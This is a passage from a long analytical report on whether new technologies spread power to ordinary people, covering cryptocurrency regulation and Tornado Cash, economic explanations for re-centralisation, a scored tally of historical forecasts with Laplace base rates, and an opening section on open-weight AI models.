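Governments regulated the places where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The US Treasury said in 2013 that exchanges were money transmitters, which meant they had to register and guard against money laundering. In 2017 a federal court ordered the American exchange Coinbase to give the tax authorities records on more than 13,000 customers.

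Makarov and Schoar doubted that such rules could work if applied one exchange at a time. They traced money from Hydra, a huge online drug market, and found that it went mostly to exchanges that did not check customers' identities, including Binance. There it mixed with other money and became almost untraceable. But German police shut down Hydra in April 2022, and Binance pleaded guilty to American charges in November 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

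Bitcoin's public ledger also helped the police, because it is permanent. Nakamoto's statement that participants can be anonymous was true only of those who never made a mistake that exposed them. In 2022 American investigators seized about 94,000 bitcoins that a hacker had stolen from an exchange in 2016. Mixers, services that pool many people's coins to hide where they came from, give only partial protection. A jury convicted the operator of one, Bitcoin Fog, in 2024. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

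Stablecoins brought companies back to the centre of the system. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar, and backs with cash and government debt. The largest issuer, Tether, had more than $180 billion of tokens in circulation in late 2025. Issuers can freeze tokens at any address. In March 2025 Tether froze about $28 million belonging to Garantex, a Russian exchange under American sanctions, which then suspended its services. The GENIUS Act, which became American law in July 2025, requires issuers to back their tokens fully with safe assets and to be able to freeze tokens when legally required.

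Large investors then bought bitcoin itself. American regulators approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin in January 2024, and by late 2025 these held around 6% of all bitcoins. Coinbase kept the coins for most of the funds. The funds' shareholders profit if the price rises, but they cannot use their shares to pay anyone without an intermediary. Strategy, a software company turned bitcoin investor, held another 3%. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the government to create a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve from coins it had seized, then estimated at 200,000.

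### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash was the hardest case for the authorities because nobody could switch it off. It is a mixer that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum, and its developers gave up their power to change the core programs in 2020. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as one ether, along with a scrambled version of a secret. The user later withdraws the same amount to a fresh address by proving mathematically that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. If 100 people have deposited, an observer has a one in 100 chance of guessing which deposit the withdrawal came from.

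In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. That was close to the total amount ever sent through the service. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, promptly froze the tokens at the sanctioned addresses. By November nearly 80% of new Ethereum blocks came through intermediaries that left out sanctioned transactions. But Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a withdrawal with a one in five chance of getting into each block would wait about a minute on average. Even if most block producers boycott a payment, they barely delay it unless they also reject blocks from producers who don't take part.

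The authorities had more success against the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in May 2024 for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

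A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the law the government had used to sanction the mixer Tornado Cash did not cover programs that nobody can alter or control, because they are not property (Basis Desk, *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained*, 2026). The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the mixer still works. Barrington reported in November that a hacker who stole $270 million had begun moving tens of millions of dollars through it after two months of inactivity (*A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*, 2026).

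Weak cryptography may prove a greater threat to Tornado Cash than the courts. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that on 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, urged people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash. The Foundation said that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system that such privacy apps use, but that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. Tornado Cash is hard to repair because nobody can update its core programs, the same feature that had protected it from the Treasury.

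### Where people gained

The forecasters' case is strongest where governments or banks treat people badly. In October 2020 a Nigerian women's group raising money for protests against police violence lost its bank account and turned to bitcoin donations. Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption organisation in Russia also raised money in bitcoin. These sums were small by national standards, but they reached people whom a bank could have cut off.

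Inflation probably accounts for far more use. Prices in Argentina rose by almost 290% in the year to April 2024. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that Argentines received about $91 billion of it in the year to June 2024 and Nigerians about $59 billion. Those totals include speculation and repeated transfers of the same money, and Chainalysis infers users' countries partly from web traffic. In Argentina most of the volume was in stablecoins. Savers had good reason to prefer them to bitcoin, which fell from about $75,000 to under $48,000 in the month to 6 December 2026. An Argentine who holds dollar stablecoins avoids the peso but depends on a private issuer and, increasingly, on American law. So far digital money has mostly spread the use of the dollar, whereas Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected it to weaken central banks generally.

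Cryptocurrency has disappointed as a way to send remittances. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in September 2021 and offered $30 to anyone who downloaded the government's app, partly to make it cheaper for Salvadorans abroad to send money home. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households and found that most people who downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the bonus. Less than 2% of the country's remittances came through cryptocurrency wallets in the following years. In 2025, after agreeing a loan with the International Monetary Fund, El Salvador made accepting bitcoin voluntary. Dollar stablecoins may do better elsewhere, but recipients still have to convert them into money that local shops accept.

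Cryptocurrency works for evading sanctions, but the main beneficiaries are states. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Such thefts weaken the American government's hold over North Korea's government but give ordinary North Koreans no more power over it.

### The five tests

| Test | Bitcoin and similar coins | Dollar stablecoins |
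| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | In part, since many millions own some, but mostly through exchanges | In part, mainly among traders and people with weak currencies |
| Capability | Yes, people can pay without a bank, though few do | Yes, people can hold and send dollars without a bank account |
| Power relative to states | A small gain for people whom banks or governments cut off | A gain on governments with weak currencies, but the United States gained too |
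| Power relative to firms | Little, since exchanges, pools and funds handle most of the activity | Little, since the issuer can freeze anyone's tokens |
| Durability after about twenty years | Bitcoin has worked for almost 18 years | Too early to tell |

The forecast in *The Sovereign Individual* failed, as May's did, because tax revenue in rich countries has held up. Its defenders could say that it should be judged from 2009, when the kind of money it relied on appeared, but since then governments have been making that money harder to hide from tax authorities. Dozens of countries have agreed to exchange information about people's cryptocurrency accounts from 2027.

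Nakamoto's claim came true in part. Anyone with an internet connection can still pay a stranger without a financial institution, and China's crackdown showed that this does not depend on any one government's consent. But most owners chose to rely on companies, and Nakamoto's design could not have handled all their payments otherwise. Finney's prediction of bitcoin banks came true, although they mostly handle speculation and dollars rather than the everyday bitcoin payments he had in mind.

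## Why does power gather again after a technology spreads?

Bitcoin was designed to work without banks, yet most of its owners handed their coins to exchanges. Power also gathered again after printing, radio and the web spread, but with different groups each time. Economists, engineers and historians have proposed several explanations, but none fits every case.

### Costs that fall with size

A firm that sells software or radio programmes spends a lot before it has any customers and very little on each extra one. If it spends *F* at the start and *c* on each customer, its average cost per customer with *q* customers is *F*/*q* + *c*. If *F* is $1,000,000 and *c* is $1, the average cost is $1,001 with 1,000 customers and $2 with 1,000,000.

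| Customers | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $101 |
| 100,000 | $11 |
| 1,000,000 | $2 |
| 10,000,000 | $1.10 |

When a product is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, a firm with a million customers can charge $3 and make a profit, while a rival with 10,000 would lose $98 on every sale at that price. As customers leave the rival for the large firm, the rival's cost per sale rises and the large firm's falls. According to *Diminished to Death* in The Wilson Quarterly, the first copy of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later copy cost $3, so the average cost would be $53 for a million copies and $3.50 for 100 million. In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996), the economist W. Brian Arthur contrasted such businesses with the ones economists had traditionally studied, where companies that get ahead eventually run into limits. A farmer who expands, for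 example, has to start planting worse land.

Falling costs help to explain why NBC and CBS, which could spread the cost of one programme over many stations, outgrew independent broadcasters, but not why a market would end up with only one firm. In the table, a firm with ten million customers spends only 90 cents less per customer than a firm a tenth of its size, so several large firms could survive. Falling costs also don't explain Bitcoin's mining pools, which small miners joined mainly to get a steadier income.

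The advantage disappears when competitors do not have to pay *F* themselves. A small hosting company can run Linux without paying any of the large cost of writing it. But it still has to buy its own machines, and Amazon can do that more cheaply.

### Why an early lead grows

In *The end of Internet history?* (2010), the legal scholar Tim Wu listed network effects alongside economies of scale as reasons to expect a few firms to dominate online. For example, two messaging services that cannot exchange messages might have 60,000 and 40,000 users. If each newcomer has nine friends spread randomly among the existing users, and joins the service that more of them use, about 73% of newcomers will choose the larger service, even if it is no better than its rival. After 100,000 people join, its share will have risen from 60% to 67%, and about 86% of the next group will choose it. Santa Fe Institute's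 *Increasing Returns* describes how a technology that gets ahead in this way can lock in much of its market.

This would not happen if the two services exchanged messages, because newcomers could reach all nine friends from either. A lead also matters less when people mostly care about contacts nearby. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* (Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, 2011) cites an AT&T graph in which 98% of calls from cities went no more than fifty miles. That weakens the explanation historians have often given for the decline of the independent American telephone companies, which is that Bell controlled the long-distance lines. In Muncie, Indiana, Bell's subscribers could call New York, while the independent company's could call towns ten or twenty miles away, which was probably more useful to most of them.

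The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, disputes that a head start in high-technology markets becomes insurmountable. Wu himself pointed out in 2010 that Yahoo, AOL and Microsoft had all fallen from dominant positions. But Facebook was already the largest social network then, and it still is.

Network effects explain the dominance of Windows and Facebook well, but not the concentration of radio, since a listener gains nothing when someone else tunes in to the same station. They also don't always work against ordinary people. Because WhatsApp's network was so large, more than a billion people got encrypted messages when the company switched encryption on.

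### The part that stays scarce

Cheaper technology can also move power from one company to another without giving any to users.

1. A service is worth $10 to a user and needs two inputs, A and B. One firm owns A and another owns B, so between them they can charge up to $10.
2. A new technology lets anyone copy A for nothing.
3. The user still needs B, so its owner can now charge up to $10 alone.

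If instead two firms competed to sell B, and each could supply it for $1, the price would fall towards $1 and the user would keep most of the $10. In the Columbia Magazine interview *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*, Wu defines "extraction" as the power to take more than people would pay in a competitive market. By that definition, the owner of B can extract up to $9.

Power can gather again around a bottleneck, a part of a system that everyone needs and few parties control. Most of the technologies in the earlier cases still had one after they spread.

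| Technology | What became cheap or free | What stayed scarce | Who held it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio | Receivers | Licences and popular programmes | Governments and networks |
| Personal computers | Hardware | The operating system most programs needed | Microsoft |
| Free software | Source code | The right to change what a phone runs | Phone makers and app stores |
| The web | Publishing | Readers' attention | Search engines and social networks |
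| Bitcoin | Paying without a bank | Easy ways to exchange coins for ordinary money | Exchanges |

Even the German lords of the Reformation fit this pattern, since rival churches needed protection that only a ruler could give. Chinese social media is an exception, because the government controlled all the sites even though no single one was a bottleneck.

Bottlenecks are easier to spot afterwards than in advance. The management scholar Clayton Christensen argued that once an industry's parts become standard, the ability to make money "migrates to whoever controls the performance-defining subsystem", as Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* quotes him. But in 2007 he predicted that the iPhone would not succeed. The mechanism also doesn't explain why only one firm owns the bottleneck. The law limited the number of radio licences, whereas Google's lead in search probably comes more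 from scale and its payments for default placement.

### Paying others to run things

Some concentration comes from choices that are sensible for each person who makes them. Suppose that running a personal email server takes 30 hours a year, that the owner values their time at $15 an hour, and that a company will do the job for $20 a year. Paying the company saves $430 a year, so only people who value their independence at more than $430 a year will run their own server. This calculation leaves out the power that the company gains when millions of people make the same choice.

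The American Prospect (2011) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. People can build anything on an open computer, including viruses, and the resulting trouble drives users to safer devices that one company controls, such as the iPhone.

Convenience is a better explanation than scale for why Bitcoin owners use exchanges. It doesn't explain why power gathered again in American radio, because most listeners never had a real chance to run a station, or on Iran's internet, where the government made the choice for users.

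### Why open standards did not prevent this

A company could dominate email even though anyone may set up a server that exchanges messages with every other. Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has worked on web standards since the 1990s, explains why in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), published as RFC 9518 in the series engineers use for internet standards and commentary. It gives his own view, not an agreed position. By centralisation he means that one party or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or profit from the use of some internet function.

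He mainly argues that an open standard allows many suppliers but cannot make people use them. As junk mail increased, email servers needed more complicated defences, so more people paid a specialist to run one for them. The large providers that resulted also decide for themselves what counts as junk. If one of them rejects mail from a small server, that server's users can no longer email a large part of the world and can do little about it.

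Companies can also adopt an open standard but leave out the part that makes it open. XMPP is a chat standard that lets people on different services talk to each other, as email does. Many of the largest services that used it switched this feature off, so their users could only talk to people on the same service. Nobody could stop them because internet standards are voluntary.

In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?*, Nottingham argues that decentralising one part of a system often moves control to another part. Blockchains spread the work of processing payments, but someone still has to coordinate changes to the software, as happened when Ethereum abandoned mining.

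He does not consider all centralisation harmful. The system that translates website names into network addresses needs a single master list, for example, or the same name could lead to different sites. He also thinks people can rely on a company without falling under its control if they can easily switch to another, and he notes that lawmakers are increasingly proposing to require services to work together. Encryption can also help. Intermediaries on the early web could read and alter pages without the reader or the website knowing, but encrypted connections now limit most of them to basic routing information.

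### Amplification

George Gilder and others reasoned that because the internet carries an individual's data in the same way as a corporation's, power would move from large organisations to individuals. In *Real-Time Politics* (Agre, 2002), the information scholar Philip Agre replied that power depends on much more than the ability to exchange data. A company's brand and the contacts a politician has built up over many years are still useful online.

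1. Institutions such as political parties, companies and professions give people goals and customary ways of pursuing them.
2. People take up a new technology where it helps with those goals, and mostly ignore it elsewhere.
3. Whatever they were already doing together becomes stronger.
4. Different groups pursue conflicting goals, so the result depends on whose efforts grew most.

Agre distinguished amplification from the reinforcement view that Danziger and his co-authors had reached from their survey of local governments. Writers who hold that view usually ask whether a technology has corrected some inequality, and conclude that it has left the powerful in place. Agre thought the answer could vary. Suppose an established party has a strength of 100 and its challenger 80. If the internet doubles both, the established party still leads, by 200 to 160. If it doubles the established party's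 strength but triples the challenger's, the challenger leads by 240 to 200. The technology only amplifies existing efforts in both cases, but in the second it changes who leads.

His own examples include both strong and weak groups. Lee Felsenstein, a Berkeley activist and engineer, helped invent the personal computer to ease the work of volunteers who kept lists of political events. Cheaper opinion research helped presidential candidates compete for voters in the middle, which made national elections closer, but it also helped parties draw congressional districts in their own favour, which left few of those seats competitive.

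A technology cannot amplify a desire that people don't already have. This fits the behaviour of the Beijing students who ignored their free tools for getting past censorship until researchers paid them to read foreign news. It also fits the finding that mobile phones increased protest in Africa only during economic downturns. The decline of newspapers is harder to explain this way, because they were rich and well organised when the internet arrived.

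Agre could reply that the internet amplified their competitors even more, but this shows how hard his account is to disprove. He conceded that people use the internet in too many ways for anyone to add up the effects. His account is therefore more useful for deciding what to look at than for predicting who will gain.

### Cheap and expensive weapons

The novelist George Orwell gave the cost of a technology more weight than Agre does. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), published two months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, he argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend to be despotic, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets and hand grenades democratic ones. People could make muskets almost anywhere, which he thought had made the American and French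 revolutions possible. Governments find it harder to rule by force when many people can arm themselves.

Orwell admitted that there would be exceptions, and wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only "so long as there is no answer to it". It also has to be the weapon that decides the contest. Owning a cheap radio receiver gave listeners little power, because they needed a transmitter to reach the public. Orwell noted that people had expected radio to promote understanding between countries, but that it had instead cut countries off from each other.

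Of the earlier cases, encryption fits his rule best. It costs users almost nothing, and intelligence agencies cannot cheaply read everyone's messages. But police found an answer, which was to break into individual phones. Posting online is cheap too, but the Chinese government can also do it cheaply, with far more staff.

The rule does not explain why the English press became freer in 1695, since the technology had barely changed. Orwell's own forecast was only partly right. He expected a few huge states to avoid war with one another, and the United States and the Soviet Union did avoid fighting each other directly. He also feared the bomb would leave subject peoples unable to revolt, but within about twenty years most European colonies in Africa and Asia were independent. Nuclear weapons were of little use against strikers and guerrillas.

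### Wu's cycle

The law often changed just as an industry was becoming closed, and neither cost nor convenience explains why. In a passage from *The Master Switch* (2010), which Aldrich reproduces in *Quote from The Master Switch by Tim Wu*, Wu describes a typical path "from somebody's hobby to somebody's industry", and from an open channel to one that a single company or cartel controls.

At first, amateurs and small firms experiment with a new medium. Customers become frustrated with its quality, and established businesses see it as a threat. A powerful industrialist then offers a more reliable service and takes control of the industry, often with the government's help. Once the industry has been closed for long enough, inventors or the government open it again.

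American telephones followed this path fairly closely. Independent companies still had 45% of the market in 1913, when AT&T settled with the government and agreed to limit its purchases of rivals. Its takeovers then fell sharply, according to Decherney and colleagues, which suggests policy was slowing AT&T down. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if regulators approved them. Government therefore helped to close the industry, and later helped to reopen it by breaking up AT&T in 1984. It played a similar role in the English book trade, which the Crown's charter closed and Parliament reopened by letting licensing lapse.

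But Decherney and colleagues found exceptions in most of the industries Wu studied. American television never had an open, amateur period. President Nixon's policies and an ambitious businessman, Ted Turner, opened up cable television. As the industry matured, the share of cable channels in which cable companies had an ownership stake fell from half in 1990 to only 6% in 2009. AOL and Time Warner merged to combine internet access with films and television, but they lost shareholders about $200 billion and did not dominate the internet. Linux is another exception, since its code has stayed open for more than thirty years.

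In his 2010 article, Wu gave three reasons why the internet might not close: its design separates the carrying of data from the services that use it, Americans had become more suspicious of large organisations, and investors were willing to fund challengers. J.P. Morgan had deprived AT&T's competitors of credit in the 1910s, whereas investors in 2010 were backing Skype against the telephone companies. Microsoft bought Skype the next year and closed it in 2025. Wu had become gloomier by then. According to a summary by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he argues in *The Age of Extraction* that platforms use convenience to make switching to competitors exhausting.

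Wu's remedy is to have different companies control the different parts of an information industry, so that a company that runs a network does not also control what people send over it. Decherney and colleagues object that American regulators had already tried this with telephone companies, and that it delayed services such as caller ID at a cost of more than $1 billion a year.

The advantages that let companies dominate a market can also let them dominate politics, a pattern the political scientist Charles Lindblom called "circularity". The pattern does not always hold, since the US government reopened the telephone industry against the wishes of AT&T, then the largest American corporation, although the Justice Department's case took more than seven years to settle.

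## How often were the forecasts right, and how far can the tally be trusted?

Wu's cycle and the other explanations deal with why power becomes concentrated again. Counting the verdicts gives a rough estimate of how often it does.

### The scorecard

| Technology | Spread | Capability | Power relative to states | Power relative to firms | Durability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printing | Yes | Yes | In part | Little | In part |
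| Radio | Receivers only | People could hear but rarely speak | No | No | No |
| Personal computers | Yes | In part | Little | No | Capability only |
| Free software | Yes, mostly inside other products | Developers only | Little | In part | Yes, for developers |
| The internet | Yes | Mostly | In part | In part | In part |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | Too early |
| Cryptocurrency | In part | Yes, though few use it | Slight | Little | Too early |

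Some rows combine very different places. The printing row covers both the German lands and England, and the internet row covers both democracies and autocracies. None of the 14 entries on power is a plain yes.

The counter-forecasts did better.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cartoonist, 1888 | Bell will ensnare telephone users | Came true, after an interruption |
| Casson, 1910 | Authority over telephones will run up to the federal government | Came true |
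| The Nation, 1922 | Whoever controls radio stations will shape what listeners think | In part |
| Radio Age, 1924 | Whoever controls the wires can control broadcasting | In part, since it named the wrong company |
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958 | Computers will return control to top managers | In part |
| Winner, 1984 | Computers will mainly benefit large organisations | Largely came true |
| Chaum, 1985 | Organisations will pool their records on everyone | Came true |
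| Ronfeldt, 1992 | Control of information will become a dominant source of power | Too vague |
| Stoll, 1995 | Online news and shopping will not replace newspapers and shops | Failed |
| Lessig, 1999 | Businesses and governments will redesign the internet to control it | Largely came true |
| Kalathil and Boas, 2003 | The internet does not necessarily threaten authoritarian rule | Came true |
| Finney, 2010 | Bitcoin will need banks | Came true |

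Seven of these 12 came true fully or largely, three came true in part, one failed and one was too vague to judge. Of 23 forecasts that power would decentralise, none came true outright, 11 came true in part, ten failed and two were too vague. The ten failures include Freeh's warning to Congress, which counts as a forecast of decentralisation because he, like May, expected encryption to weaken the state.

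The sceptics' forecasts were easier to get right, since most of them predicted that powerful organisations would stay powerful. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Famous pessimists who predict upheaval also have a poor record. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

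### From verdicts to a base rate

A base rate is the share of past cases in which something happened. Technologies are better cases to count here than forecasts, because nine of the 23 hopeful forecasts were about the internet and Gilder contributed to two of them.

With so few cases, the raw share can mislead. If something happened in none of seven cases, the raw share is 0%, but that doesn't show it is impossible. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in the next case as (*k*+1)/(*n*+2), where *k* is the number of successes and *n* the number of cases. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

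The rule assumes that every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. The chance of seven failures in a row is (1−*p*)⁷, so seven failures make high values of *p* much less plausible. Weighting each value of *p* by that chance gives an average of 1/9, or 11%. This is the integral of *p*(1−*p*)⁷, which is 1/72, divided by the integral of (1−*p*)⁷, which is 1/8, both taken from 0 to 1.

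One test of the forecasts is whether people gained a lasting new capability. All seven technologies pass if hearing distant speakers counts as the new capability for radio, so the estimate is 8/9, or 89%. If the capability must be the one forecasters promised, radio fails and the estimate falls to 78%.

The other question is whether people gained relative to large organisations. No technology brought ordinary people an outright and lasting gain on both states and firms, which gives the 11% above. The figure is much higher if we count technologies that helped a sizeable group gain on one kind of organisation and keep most of that gain so far. Printing then counts because of the break with Rome, free software because developers became more independent of their suppliers, the internet because voters in democracies learned more about their rulers, and encryption because it stopped most mass reading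 of messages. Cryptocurrency doesn't count because it helped too few people. Four out of seven gives 5/9, or 56%.

These estimates are very uncertain. Under Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true rate of partial gains is between 29% and 81%. For outright gains, the 90% range is from under 1% to 31%.

### Which technologies belong in the class?

Technologies can be grouped in many ways, and the choice of group affects the tally. Elon University notes that people predicted world peace from the telegraph, radio, the telephone and television before they predicted it from the internet, which is a good reason to add the telegraph and television to the tally. Neither gave ordinary people much more power. Telegrams were expensive, Western Union came to dominate the American telegraph business, and television stations needed licences, as radio stations did.

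Someone who expects decentralisation could add firearms and photocopying to the tally instead. Orwell counted the musket as a democratic weapon, although kings' armies had both muskets and cannon. Daniel Ellsberg used a photocopier to copy the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers published in 1971. Soviet officials were worried enough about photocopiers to keep them locked up.

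| Cases counted | Lasting new capability | Partial gain on large organisations | Outright gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The seven technologies | 7 of 7, so 89% | 4 of 7, so 56% | 0 of 7, so 11% |
| The five with a 20-year record | 5 of 5, so 86% | 3 of 5, so 57% | 0 of 5, so 14% |
| The seven, the telegraph and television | 9 of 9, so 91% | 4 of 9, so 45% | 0 of 9, so 9% |
| The seven, firearms and photocopying | 9 of 9, so 91% | 6 of 9, so 64% | 0 of 9, so 9% |
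| The seven and the six on Winner's list | 10 of 13, so 73% | 4 of 13, so 33% | 0 of 13, so 7% |

Winner's list, which runs from the factory system to nuclear power, probably pulls the estimate too low because he chose his examples to show how empty talk of liberation could be. A reader who accepts Orwell's whole argument about muskets would count firearms as an outright gain, which raises the estimate from 9% to 18%.

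The tally also depends on how long after a forecast the outcome is judged. Twenty years after *Macaria*, England was about to bring back press licensing. Two hundred years after it, English printers had worked without licensing for almost 150 years, and two hundred years after Condorcet's *Sketch*, most of Europe's remaining kings had little power. For printing alone, the estimate for an outright gain is 1/3 at 20 years and 2/3 at 200. No other technology in the table is old enough for the longer test, and radio will not be until the 2120s. Over two centuries it is also hard to separate the effect of printing from that of schools, railways and elections. A later date does not always favour the optimists, since telephone users had gained power relative to AT&T when judged in 1905 but not in 1934.

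### What weakens the tally

Laplace's rule treats each case as a separate trial, but these cases overlap. Free software spread through personal computers and the internet, and encrypted messages and bitcoin payments both travel over the internet. If all the computing cases count as one, the only three cases are printing, radio and computing. The estimate for an outright gain then rises from 11% to 20%, but only because there are fewer cases to pull it away from the rule's starting value of one half.

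People also remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. Barlow's declaration is still famous, but hardly anyone quotes the people who expected the internet to change politics only a little. Elon University's archive of early internet predictions partly corrects for this, with more than 4,000 predictions from about a thousand people. The university spent a month identifying 200 prominent internet figures and eight months searching for what they and others had written or said between 1990 and 1995. But a search that starts from prominent names will miss obscure sceptics, and Gates and Negroponte are over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. According to Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database*, many of the quotations also came through reporters, who may have misquoted people or taken them out of context.

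The predictions in the archive are more balanced than the slogans of the period. Elon University reports that commentators mostly agreed that the internet would increase civic involvement and that governments and businesses would use networks to track people. Howard Rheingold, for example, wrote in 1993 that people could build "a grassroots electronic democracy" if they kept their freedom to speak and access did not become a privilege of the wealthy. Elon does not score the predictions, because it considers it too soon to judge most of them.

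*Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) revisits eight forecasts about 2020 from expert surveys conducted between 2005 and 2011. In 2011, 51% of the experts chose a scenario in which technology firms from democracies would have to protect citizens from their own governments, and would face penalties for helping to block protesters. Another 34% expected such firms to make their services less useful to dissidents and to earn significant income from censoring for authoritarian governments. Neither scenario came true as written. Some companies did help governments to censor, and in 2019 there were 213 internet shutdowns in 33 countries. The experts volunteered, so they were not a random sample. They were still too hopeful about power even though they answered set questions, which reduces the bias towards bold forecasts that people remember.

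Vague wording makes scoring depend on the judge. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true might differ depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Someone scoring the forecast today also knows how the internet turned out, and can easily interpret the wording to match.

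Muehlhauser looked for a large set of long-range forecasts to measure their typical accuracy, but could not find one without serious flaws. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare their forecasts with. They also had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check the results. Forecasts also go unchecked in more technical fields. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a paper that listed ten research communities expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and included a promise to score the list once data for 2021 were available. A search found no such scoring.

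Nobody can observe what would have happened without the technology either. In the earlier example of the citizen and the ministry, the ministry's lead grew from 100 times to 300 times, so the technology counts as a "no". But if the lead would have grown to 500 times without it, the technology helped the citizen. Encryption may be such a case, because states' other means of surveillance grew so much over the same period. Economists have tried to estimate what would have happened without printing or German radio, but they haven't done so for most of the other cases.

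Some of the forecasts were calls to action. Plattes's dialogue addressed Parliament, Hughes wanted programmers to write code, and Barlow was protesting against a law. Such writers may have exaggerated to win support, and a successful campaign could make its own forecast come true, as Stallman's partly did. A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. Lessig described what would happen if nobody intervened, so his forecast would have scored worse if people had acted on it.

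### What happened when people scored futurists in bulk

One reviewer, a software engineer, tried to avoid picking people for having been right or wrong by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He took their predictions as written, left out those that said only that something "may" happen, and counted the rest.

| Forecaster | How the reviewer found them | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
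| Michio Kaku, physicist | Wikipedia's list | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | Wikipedia's list | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Memory | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Memory | 100%, by his own count |

Several of the other forecasters were too vague to score, or had made too few predictions that were due. They included Alvin Toffler, who wrote in 1970 that flexible "adhocracies" would replace bureaucracies in companies and governments between 1995 and 2020. Dixon predicted in 1998 that untraceable online transactions would end income tax as people knew it by 2020, much as May and *The Sovereign Individual* had.

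The accurate forecasters in the table are weaker evidence than the inaccurate ones. The reviewer added them because he remembered them being right, and he acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. Most of Yegge's predictions also covered only the next five to ten years.

Other scorers have reached much higher figures. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, but the reviewer got 7% from the list Diamandis cited. Arb Research, which scored the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, judged about half of Isaac Asimov's long-range predictions correct. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to extract and score predictions from one of Asimov's articles. Of the ten that matched Arb's, seven received the same score, though the model's scoring was generally harsher.

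Forecasters may also have been overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, re-examined 100 technical forecasts by Kahn and Wiener. A panel of eight experts had judged about 45% of them accurate, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90% to 95% to come true.

The reviewer of Wikipedia's futurists found that the better forecasters knew their subject in detail and judged their own past mistakes harshly. The worse ones applied one big idea to everything, often the assumption that exponential growth would continue, and expected new technology to solve problems it could not. Pool had similarly concluded that the best telephone forecasts considered the market as well as the engineering.

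The forecasts about power partly fit this pattern. Finney based his prediction of bitcoin banks on the network's limited capacity, Radio Age based its forecast on who owned the wires, and Kalathil and Boas based theirs on a study of what eight governments were doing. Gilder and Barlow relied much more on one big idea about what networks are like. But May knew a great deal about cryptography and was still wrong about taxes, because the outcome depended on how most people earn and spend money.

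## What do people claim open AI models will do to power, and who controls those models now?

People now also forecast that AI models anyone can download will spread power more widely. Human rights campaigners and Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, both say this, but they expect different groups to benefit.

### What a developer publishes

A language model is mostly a huge list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds. A developer sets the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of text, using thousands of specialised chips that adjust the weights slightly whenever the model predicts the next word badly. The owner of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send their questions there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run, copy or fine-tune the model,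 which means training it a little further on their own examples.

| Part | Usually published? | What having it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, and code to run them | Yes | Running, copying and adapting the model |
| Training data | Rarely | Checking what the model learned from |
| Training code | Rarely | Repeating or improving the training |
| Computing power | No | Training a new model, or running a large one |

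People often call these models open source, but few meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires an account of the training data. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked 16 notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none included that account.

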